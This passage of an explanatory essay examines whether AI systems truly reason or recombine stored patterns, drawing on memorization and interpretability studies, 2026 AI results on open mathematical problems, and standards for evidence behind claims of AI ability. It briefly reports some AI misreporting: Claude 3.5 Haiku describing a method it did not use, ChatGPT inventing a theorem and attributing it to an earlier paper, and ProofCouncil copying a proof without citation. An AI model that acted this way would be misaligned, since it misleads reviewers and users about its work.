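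A less demanding approach compares a model's probabilities with counts in its training data. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) count how often word pairs, such as "Tomorrow" and the German "Morgen", appear together, and check whether the model's predictions follow these counts. Larger models in the Pythia family were more accurate on both TriviaQA, a quiz about facts, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, but their predictions matched the counts more closely on TriviaQA and less closely on MMLU. The researchers conclude that models memorize for knowledge and generalize for reasoning. The claim about knowledge is well supported, but the claim about reasoning is less certain, because a model that stops following counts of word pairs may be following some longer pattern that nobody counted.

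The most direct method is to look inside the model for the steps it uses. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues with a tiny transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. At first the network got the training examples right and new ones wrong, as if it had memorized them. Much later in training, it suddenly became almost perfect on new sums. By then it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and added the angles, which works for every pair. In another experiment that Grunewald cites, a network trained on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the moves the network predicted changed to match.

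These are small networks with one task each, and larger models do arithmetic less neatly. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), found that several language models, including one with 8 billion parameters, use many simple rules rather than a single procedure. Individual units each follow one rule, such as responding whenever the result lies in a certain range. No rule gives the answer alone, but together they make the right answer the most probable.

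In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku that found something in between. To add 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated that the sum was in the nineties, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The features for 6 and 9 also became active when the model had to work out a date in a list of references, so they were not tied to questions about sums. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

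The same study examined two-step recall. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. But the model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut it could have learned from texts that mention both cities. Anthropic's researchers said that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their clear examples may not be typical.

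Sohee Yang and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts by leaving out questions whose subject and answer occur together in training texts. One remaining question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models could combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer about 80% of the time when that answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. An ability that looks general can therefore cover one kind of fact and not another.

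### Which predictions keep the critique testable?

The claim that a system only fills in templates can't be tested if the critic chooses the template after seeing the output, because some template will always fit. Claims of new ability have the same problem, since someone who has already seen an answer can always name an ability that it shows. To make the template claim testable, the critic has to say in advance what the system has stored, because each kind of stored pattern should fail at a different point.

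| What the system has stored | Change that should make it fail |
|---|---|
| A particular text | A question that the text does not answer |
| A type of question with a list of answers | New values for which the list has no entry |
| A procedure tied to familiar words | Random names for the same objects and actions |
| A procedure for problems of a limited size | Larger problems of the same kind |
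| A procedure with one setting fixed | A changed rule, such as carrying at nine |
| A fully general procedure | None of these, apart from running out of time or memory |

Kambhampati reasoned that renaming the objects and actions in planning puzzles should hurt a system that relies on approximate retrieval. GPT-4's results collapsed, as he expected, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later lost very little in the same kind of test. Most of Gemini's success therefore did not depend on familiar names, whatever it had stored.

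A defender of the retrieval view could reply that the newer model retrieves procedures instead of plans. That may well be true, but then "retrieval" includes the ability to solve new planning problems, and calling the model's work retrieval is no longer a criticism. Kambhampati comes close to using the word this broadly when he writes that training a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval from memory. He is right that success on problems like those in the training set would prove little. But if his claim applied to all training, no trained system could ever show that it can plan, and neither could a person who had learned by practice. Testing the trained model on much larger problems, or on a new type of puzzle, would distinguish learning to plan from memorizing plans. In *Faith and Fate*, GPT-3 failed a test of this kind when it had to multiply larger numbers than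 it had been trained on.

Chollet's version also implied a risky prediction that systems that only fetch stored programs would do badly on ARC-AGI tasks, and for years they did. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that everyone's intuitions would need updating. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public training tasks, so this kind of task was not entirely new to it, but Chollet did not dismiss the result for that reason.

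Chollet did revise his account of how such models work. In a passage that Willison also quotes, he suggests that o3 searches for a chain of reasoning, which is a program written in ordinary language, and then follows it. He calls that chain "the artifact of knowledge recombination". This was partly guesswork, since OpenAI had not published the details. Still, one of the best-known critics had come to see recombining stored knowledge in response to a new task as a way of adapting to it. On this view, recombination can be a form of ability, and the question becomes which new problems it can solve.

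The claim that models lack meaning is harder to test. Bender, Gebru and colleagues did make a testable claim, that models passed tests of understanding by using accidental cues, and it held for the models and tests they cited. If a later model passes tests without those cues, one can still say that it manipulates form without meaning, which may be correct but no longer predicts any failure.

### People recombine too, and prediction can require a method

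Defenders often answer that people are pattern matchers too. Grunewald quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who heard a machine learning researcher call GPT-2 a brute-force statistical pattern matcher that blends up the internet, and was tempted to reply that the researcher's mother was one too. Grunewald's more serious point is that people use "just pattern matching" to mean quite different things, from rote memory to an inability to plan, and that it would be better to name the particular failure one expects.

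Human experts recombine existing material and still have ability, so recombination doesn't rule out ability. But this comparison with people gives no reason to think that any particular model has it. A student who copies an essay and a student who writes one both use other people's words, so we can't judge from that alone which of them can write.

Language models are also trained on far more text than a person reads. GPT-2's training data contained 7.7 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, almost 59 years to get through, and newer models train on far more. A person's clever answer is therefore less likely than a model's to closely follow something they have read. Kambhampati notes that the difficulty exists with people too. Asking why manhole covers are round may once have revealed something about a job candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly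 shows who has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model is like a candidate who has studied all of them.

People also dismiss a model by saying that it "only predicts the next word". This fairly describes how it produces text and most of its training, but not what it has to do to predict well. Predicting the word after "from time to" only requires remembering the phrase, while predicting what follows "27 × 62 =" requires either having stored the product or working it out. Grunewald compares the training goal to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing but also gave them abilities that have little to do with it. He imagines chimpanzees bred for a trillion years for their skill at completing texts from the internet, and suggests that they might develop a wide range of general reasoning skills.

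The thought experiment shows that a narrow goal can reward general abilities, but training may not find them. A model can greatly reduce its errors with common phrases and rough guesses, and may stop improving there. For example, transformers learned a method for multiplying longer numbers only when their training included written steps, although training with or without those steps counts as "next-word prediction".

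## What do AI solutions to open mathematical problems show?

Solving an open problem in mathematics is a harder test for a model than multiplying two numbers, which a calculator can do, because nobody has the answer yet. During 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including some of the most famous. Many of the solutions use methods that people had already published, so they also show how much recombination can achieve.

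### What can leak and what cannot

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives two reasons for testing models on open problems. The more fundamental one is that success directly shows whether AI can advance a field of research. The other is that the literature contains no complete solution for a model to reproduce. This protection against copying is temporary because, as *OEIS Open* (2026) notes, solutions can leak into training data once somebody solves the problem.

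People can also check a proof without knowing the answer beforehand. The strictest way is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Adamczewski and Bloom ask models to prove a conjecture or its negation in Lean. Their checker requires the model's theorem to be identical to the official one, allows no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A model therefore can't succeed by redefining a term or assuming the result.

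The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. An AI agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom regard only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved. Another problem depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under a second, but it remains open under a third.

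A model that solves an open problem may not have come up with all the ideas itself. The solution may already be in an old paper that nobody had connected to the problem, as happened in October 2025, or it may need only a small change to a published method. Adamczewski and Bloom treat this as a matter of degree, from a solution already in print to known techniques combined in a way that counts as real research. They warn that even a famous problem may need only a small tweak that everyone had missed. The user's prompt may also supply part of the idea. Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that outsiders usually can't see the prompts, the failed attempts or the cost.

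### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, was designed to close these gaps. For its second round, in June 2026, specialists supplied ten questions that they had answered but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors could not discuss their problems with any AI service that stores conversations, and that they wrote down in advance what was new in their solutions. The organizers also tried the candidate problems on public models and dropped two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a search found a paper from which it followed quickly.

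First Proof then ran four systems itself, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses built at universities:

- ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, which mainly used ChatGPT but also consulted Claude and Gemini
- the Moonshot Harness, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used ChatGPT
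- Momus, from Princeton, which used Gemini and suffered from technical faults

Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct, comprehensible solution fail.

ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, Moonshot and ChatGPT to five each, and Momus to one. The organizers think ProofCouncil would probably have passed on a seventh, but a technical fault prevented it from submitting anything for that problem. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone.

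| Problem | Systems that passed | What the referees said about the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | 3 | Two solutions resembled published work that they did not cite |
| 2. Möbius bands | 3 | All followed a published proof by the problem's author |
| 3. Weighted coin tosses | 1 | Some new cases, but without the connection behind the human solution |
| 4. Maps between four-dimensional boxes | 0 | The best attempt lacked the most novel human idea |
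| 5. A heat equation with random noise | 1 | A new approach |
| 6. Lattices built from trees | 2 | One followed the same strategy as the human solution |
| 7. A question in topology | 4 | Similar counterexamples |
| 8. Matroids | 0 | Promising ideas with major gaps |
| 9. A formula in algebra | 3 | Three different formulas, none of them the human one |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 0 | Two attempts had a workable approach but did not prove the key steps |

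Problem 2 shows the clearest borrowing. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper strip can form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist, only if its length is more than √3 times its width. Problem 2, his new question, was about maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so the published theorem did not apply. He predicted that an AI would have to either find its own proof or understand his and translate it into the new setting. Momus used the theorem as if it applied, and failed. The other three systems translated his proof. ProofCouncil copied Schwartz's terms and labels, in places line by line, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees would have flagged such a paper for plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

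All four systems drew on Schwartz's work, but only the three that could rework his argument solved the problem. Reworking the argument takes ability, but not the ability to discover it. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his solution could answer the new question fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

In Problem 3, the human contributors did the recombining. They considered their main new idea to be a connection between weighted coin tosses and the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil, the AI system, relied on what was in effect a case of that conjecture but did not make the connection, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled more cases. It did settle some other cases, apparently for the first time.

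Problem 5 is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise and an infinitely concentrated push at zero has only one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it does. It used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from the contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result than they had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

ChatGPT sometimes avoided the hard part of a problem. On Problem 4, all three referees noticed that it had invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

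In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, says that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work, in subject or in proof ideas, but were not necessarily harder. Systems that mainly adapt known arguments would be expected to struggle with such problems, but three unsolved problems are not much evidence. Problem 4 fits her suggestion, but Problem 10 fits less well because its contributor describes his proof as an analogue of one he had already published for groups. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some of the unsolved problems the systems lacked one critical, unexpected idea, while on others they had the right overall approach but couldn't work out all the details.

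Models can also succeed through persistence. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one system carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had identified but found too tedious to pursue.

In the third round, in October 2026, each of ten new problems was solved by at least one system, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, now built on the newer model GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Because the problems differed from June's, the two rounds don't show whether distance from published work still matters, but the June failures evidently did not reflect a lasting limit. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) points out that the three highest-scoring systems could search the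 web. The answers were unpublished, but a search could find papers with useful methods.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

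Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the results in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% had a complete Lean proof. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 put the share with Lean proofs at about 60% in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), probably because it included partial ones. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI had disclosed its prompts for only ten results, with a condensed summary of the model's attempts at each.

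In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton objects that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 partly resolves this objection, since it implies a success rate of about 9%. But without a list of the failures, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model.

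Choosing 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts creates the same selection effect that can make a screenshot worthless as evidence. The effect matters much less here because a system that could only reproduce published answers would fail on a truly open problem no matter how many times it tried.

Overlooked papers might explain some of the results. *From Solvers to Research* describes a sweep of 700 Erdős problems, eight of which turned out to have solutions in the literature. At that rate, about 46 of 4,000 problems would have published solutions, still leaving more than 320 results to explain. The real number of overlooked solutions is probably lower, because specialists watch major problems more closely than obscure ones.

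Hints in the prompts are harder to rule out while most prompts remain secret. They probably don't explain most of the results, because writing a useful hint for each of 4,000 problems would have taken a large staff of specialists, but they could explain a few. One of the most impressive results, partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure.

A 9% success rate on major open problems would have been astonishing in any earlier year, but it is not reliable success. The rate also depends heavily on how people choose the problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, passing on only those the previous model had not resolved. The models proposed answers to 125, and 84% of these passed review by another copy of the same model.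 For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom instead picked the open Erdős problems he considered most difficult and interesting.

| Problems | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unpublished problems, October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 solved |
| 200 random conjectures from recent papers | Three GPT models in turn | About 105 resolved |
| About 4,000 major open problems | OpenAI's unreleased model | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions |
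| 68 conjectures from Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra | 2 resolved |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the models and budgets differ. The Erdős test also required a proof in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it. GPT-6 Astra had up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and four other models resolved none of the conjectures under the same limits.

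### Old methods in distant places

A theorem can be new even if its proof uses only known methods. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined how new the methods were by having an AI system read the papers in 38 of the 372 groups, identify the devices that made each proof work, and compare them with earlier literature. Xie calls a device "new" if the comparison found no precedent for it, and a "new combination" if the ingredients were known but their combination or use was not.

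Both verdicts are common, often for parts of the same proof. Several times, the model applied an established theorem in a new setting. For example, it applied a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about infinite groups, and a 2009 theorem about computer circuits to a question in number theory. Mathematicians could have made these connections for years, but Xie found no sign that anyone had. Xie also found cases of "rediscovery without citation", but no new foundational theory of the kind that reorganizes a field.

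These verdicts are provisional. Some relied on the AI system's existing knowledge, without a new search for predecessors, and missing a predecessor makes a device look newer than it is.

Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions has one of the proofs that Xie rates as new. It asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. An obvious way to extend the result is to define the whole numbers among the fractions by means of an equation, but nobody had found a suitable definition. The model did without one. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

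1. Suppose that an algorithm for fractions existed.
2. To find out whether an equation has a whole-number solution, alternate between two searches.
3. One search tries whole numbers, one after another.
4. The other uses the supposed algorithm to run a series of tests, designed so that one of them must fail if there is no whole-number solution.
5. One of the searches always ends, so together they would decide the question for whole numbers, which is impossible.

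Experts disagreed about how original another result was. The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all its nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and proved the same for a large family of related functions. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" on the proof's originality. The paper containing the proof includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari was struck by the theorem, which he said nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. Both judgments can be right, since Calegari was judging the result rather than the method.

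Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a manifold (a curved space that looks flat up close) with an object made of layers, a construction from ergodic theory. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun about the large-scale curvature of spaces, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. Both papers also appear in the solutions. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and cites a common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly.

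The model presumably learned Sauer's method from his papers rather than inventing it. But the papers did not show that the method would help with these two problems, and Sauer, who was himself looking for unexpected uses, was stunned by these two. Much of research mathematics consists of recognizing that a known method applies and then making it work. So a critic may be right to call such a proof recombination, but that does not show that the ability behind it is unreal or narrow.

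One way to test an idea is to see whether it is useful elsewhere. Xie took a lemma from OpenAI's paper on circuits with three layers of gates and used it to prove a limit on circuits with any fixed number of layers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects many more such uses. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but he wrote this three days after the release, when nobody could have studied them all.

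### From a record search to the Riemann hypothesis

Among the best-known results of 2026, the elliptic-curve records depend most clearly on an old method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The new curves therefore show skill in applying and extending a known search.

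The unit-distance result is a stronger case. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved this. Bloom had criticized the use of his website to measure AI progress, partly because many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he and Adamczewski make an exception for the unit-distance problem and two others, which had been famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, and they call these solutions a watershed. So many people had worked on the unit-distance problem that they were unlikely to have overlooked an easy solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the result as an "existence proof" that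 AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics, meaning that AI has done so at least once, though this doesn't establish how often it can.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge had worked with internal versions of the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines. A Lean proof does not record which of its ideas are new or who had them. The result shows what a mathematician and an AI achieved together, but we would need their working records to tell how much each contributed.

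### Who found the Navier–Stokes method?

The same question has led to a public dispute about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

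The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

OpenAI denies that it saw the work and that its model learned from Buckmaster's prompts. Both denials could be true even if people at OpenAI had heard that the approach was promising and pointed their agents towards it. The agents may also have found the approach independently, since they had learned from much of the same literature as Buckmaster. In November, he and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy help from AI, in which the speeds become infinite without any outside force. This shows that they were doing serious work on the problem, but it does not show what OpenAI knew in September.

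The answer would affect how much of the discovery people can credit to the agents, but not the theorem, which the computer has checked. Knowing which approach will work can save most of the search, although carrying it out may still be very hard. OpenAI's instructions to the agents and dated logs of their first attempts would show whether the approach came from a person or emerged during the run. Checking whether Buckmaster's prompts reached the model would also require knowing what data OpenAI had trained it on and when.

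### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Some people suspect that AI's mathematical successes are mostly counterexamples. A machine can try many candidates, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general conjecture, while a proof of a general statement usually has to cover infinitely many cases. If they were right, the results might show more about fast searching than about reasoning.

In his December 2026 analysis, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI results on well-known problems were not disproportionately counterexamples. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, at 78 of 372 (21%).

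Jenne and colleagues got a different result from their random sample of recent conjectures, for which the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Recent conjectures have had less scrutiny, so more of them probably have easy counterexamples that nobody has tried yet. An AI reviewer classified the counterexamples from the first two rounds that had passed its check, and judged that about 60% would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. Some worked only because the conjecture left unstated a condition that its proposers had probably taken for granted, and the models' answers sometimes included a note that they refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated". In the third round, the strongest model worked on the conjectures that the other two had not resolved, and proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6.

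A high share of counterexamples may therefore reflect the problems more than the models' abilities. Counterexamples can also require new ideas, as the unit-distance result did, while some proofs in the random sample closely followed published results.

### Beyond proving theorems

All these results began with a question someone had already asked. Abouzaid and colleagues write that choosing good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can do it. Even very high scores on First Proof would leave this part of mathematics untested.

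Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. People can state a problem precisely, a model can work on it without laboratory equipment or new data, and developers can train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Checking matters just as much after training, because a system that solves 9% of hard problems is very useful if Lean or a referee can pick out the correct solutions. In medicine, the same success rate would mean about ten plausible treatments that fail for every one that works, and doctors would need slow, expensive trials to tell them apart.

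A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very weak evidence about whether a model can design a sound experiment, notice a faulty instrument or judge which of two witnesses is telling the truth. Better proofs may still help with the mathematical problems in other sciences. Aaronson thinks the October results will eventually have practical value, but says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them so far.

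## What should a public or policy claim about AI ability have to show?

Anyone who doubts a proof in Lean can recheck it with the kernel. But a legislator who hears that an AI system can protect the water supply, or a teacher who hears that one can detect cheating, usually has only the claim and perhaps a demonstration. The evidence a speaker should have to provide depends on the wording of the claim, because showing that a system did something once takes much less evidence than showing that it can do it in general.

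### Four claims and what each needs

Claims about AI ability come in roughly four strengths. In this table, each claim also needs everything listed for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence | What the speaker should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| "It did this once" | One result that somebody else has checked | Model version and date, prompts, number of attempts, human help, tools such as web search, who verified the result, and a literature search if the speaker calls the result new |
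| "It does this at a stated rate" | Many tasks, chosen before the test | How testers chose and scored the tasks, all failures and false alarms, the margin of error |
| "It does this on fresh cases" | Tasks the model cannot have seen | When testers wrote the tasks and who has had access to them, contamination checks, how the tasks differ from likely training data |
| "It has this general ability" | Fresh tasks of several kinds, including altered ones, across a stated range | Results for each kind of task, attempts to make the system fail, known limits |

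A claim about AI ability should state the number of attempts, so readers can spot possible selection effects, and disclose the prompts and any human help, so they can see how much of the work the system did. OpenAI disclosed its prompts for only ten of the 372 results it released in October 2026, so readers cannot judge the system's share of the work for the rest. A claim should also rest on a literature search, which would have prevented the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems.

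More evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. After OpenAI found that models could recite details of fixes from SWE-bench Verified, running the benchmark more times would not have made the scores more convincing.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) recommends that researchers say what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof. This is more informative than "with AI assistance". Guo would normally leave product names out of the paper and record exact versions separately. That suits a paper about mathematics, but a claim about what an AI can do means little unless it names the AI.

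Guo also gives an example of why a claim of general ability needs testers who try to break the system. In controlled studies, weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that people can understand and that exploits a persistent blind spot for certain looped groups of stones. New attacks also got past the more obvious defenses. The programs were far better than people at ordinary Go, and those games gave little hint of the weakness.

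### A claim put to a legislator

In this invented example, a company tells a state legislator that its AI "discovers unknown security flaws in the software that runs water plants" and asks for a $4 million contract. As proof, it shows one flaw its system found.

The legislator's staff ask how the system found the flaw. The company had run the system 41 times, and before the successful run an engineer had told it which part of the program to examine. An engineer at a water plant has since reproduced the flaw on a test copy, and a search of public databases turned up no earlier report. The company can therefore say that its system found one new flaw, in one of 41 runs, with a hint. That is true and fairly interesting, but it gives very little evidence of how the system would do at the next plant.

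To measure how often the system finds flaws, an outside laboratory selects 60 from past security reports and gives the system one attempt at each, without hints. All 60 are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong part of the computer's memory. The system finds 27 of them, or 45%, with a margin of error from about 33% to 58%. It also reports 63 flaws that do not exist, so seven in ten of its reports would waste an engineer's time.

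The old flaws were public, so the model may have read about them in training. To test this, the laboratory plants 40 new flaws in private copies of the software, and the system finds only ten, or 25%. Twenty of the new flaws are memory errors, and the system finds nine of these, the same rate as before. The other 20 are design mistakes, such as a control screen that lets any employee open a valve, and it finds one. The overall score therefore fell because of the new type of flaw, and there is no sign that the system depended on having read the old reports. However, the test of new memory errors was small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

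"Security flaws" includes both types, so the company's original sentence overstates what the system can do. The company could instead say that in November 2026, version 3 of its system found a little under half of the memory errors in water-plant software, including new ones, made more than two false reports for every correct one, and missed nearly all design mistakes. The contract may still be worth $4 million. To decide, the legislator also needs to know how many of the same flaws a human tester or an ordinary scanning program would find, and at what price.

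### Does the test measure what it names?

The laboratory's first test measured how well memory errors were detected, but the company would have called the result a score for finding security flaws. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

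For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models.

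Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. A paper can also use a good test without justifying it. But the share of papers with statistical tests is so low that disagreement between reviewers could hardly explain it. Without a margin of error, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and these appear in many public claims.

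Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test can mislead without any contamination. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will do with large, awkward numbers. The researchers also consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious when people treat the same scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

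One way to check a test's validity is to compare its scores with those of other tests. Scores on a reasoning test should agree with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of unrelated things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks. Such checks can show that a benchmark's name is misleading. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite a study which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mainly reflected a model's general capability. A company could have reported a rising score on one of these as progress on safety when its model had only become more capable.

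### Reporting standards and their status

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of what to disclose, but its 28 reporting criteria cover only tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Some criteria are basic, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the margin of error. Others concern the reasoning from score to conclusion. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this before the test. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

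Several criteria respond to gaps in earlier company reports. Some reports said a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic, but readers can interpret the new scores only if the company documents the change. Where details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the public report.

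STREAM is voluntary and covers how developers report a test, not how good the test is. A company could meet all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, though readers would have a much better chance of noticing the flaws.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft guide, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST uses statistical models that account for the difficulty of each question to estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy beyond the particular questions on the test. This improves on a bare percentage, but it cannot replace a contamination check, because if a model has memorized the whole test, the estimate for other questions will be too high.

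NIST has also started running tests itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency keeps the test data hidden so that models cannot train on it. The program begins with models that process both images and text.

Ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. It covers automated tests but not the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). That limit is understandable for a technical guide, but most public claims go wrong in interpreting results. For example, a tester could follow the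 guide closely and measure a 45% success rate on memory errors, and a marketing department could still write that the system "discovers security flaws".

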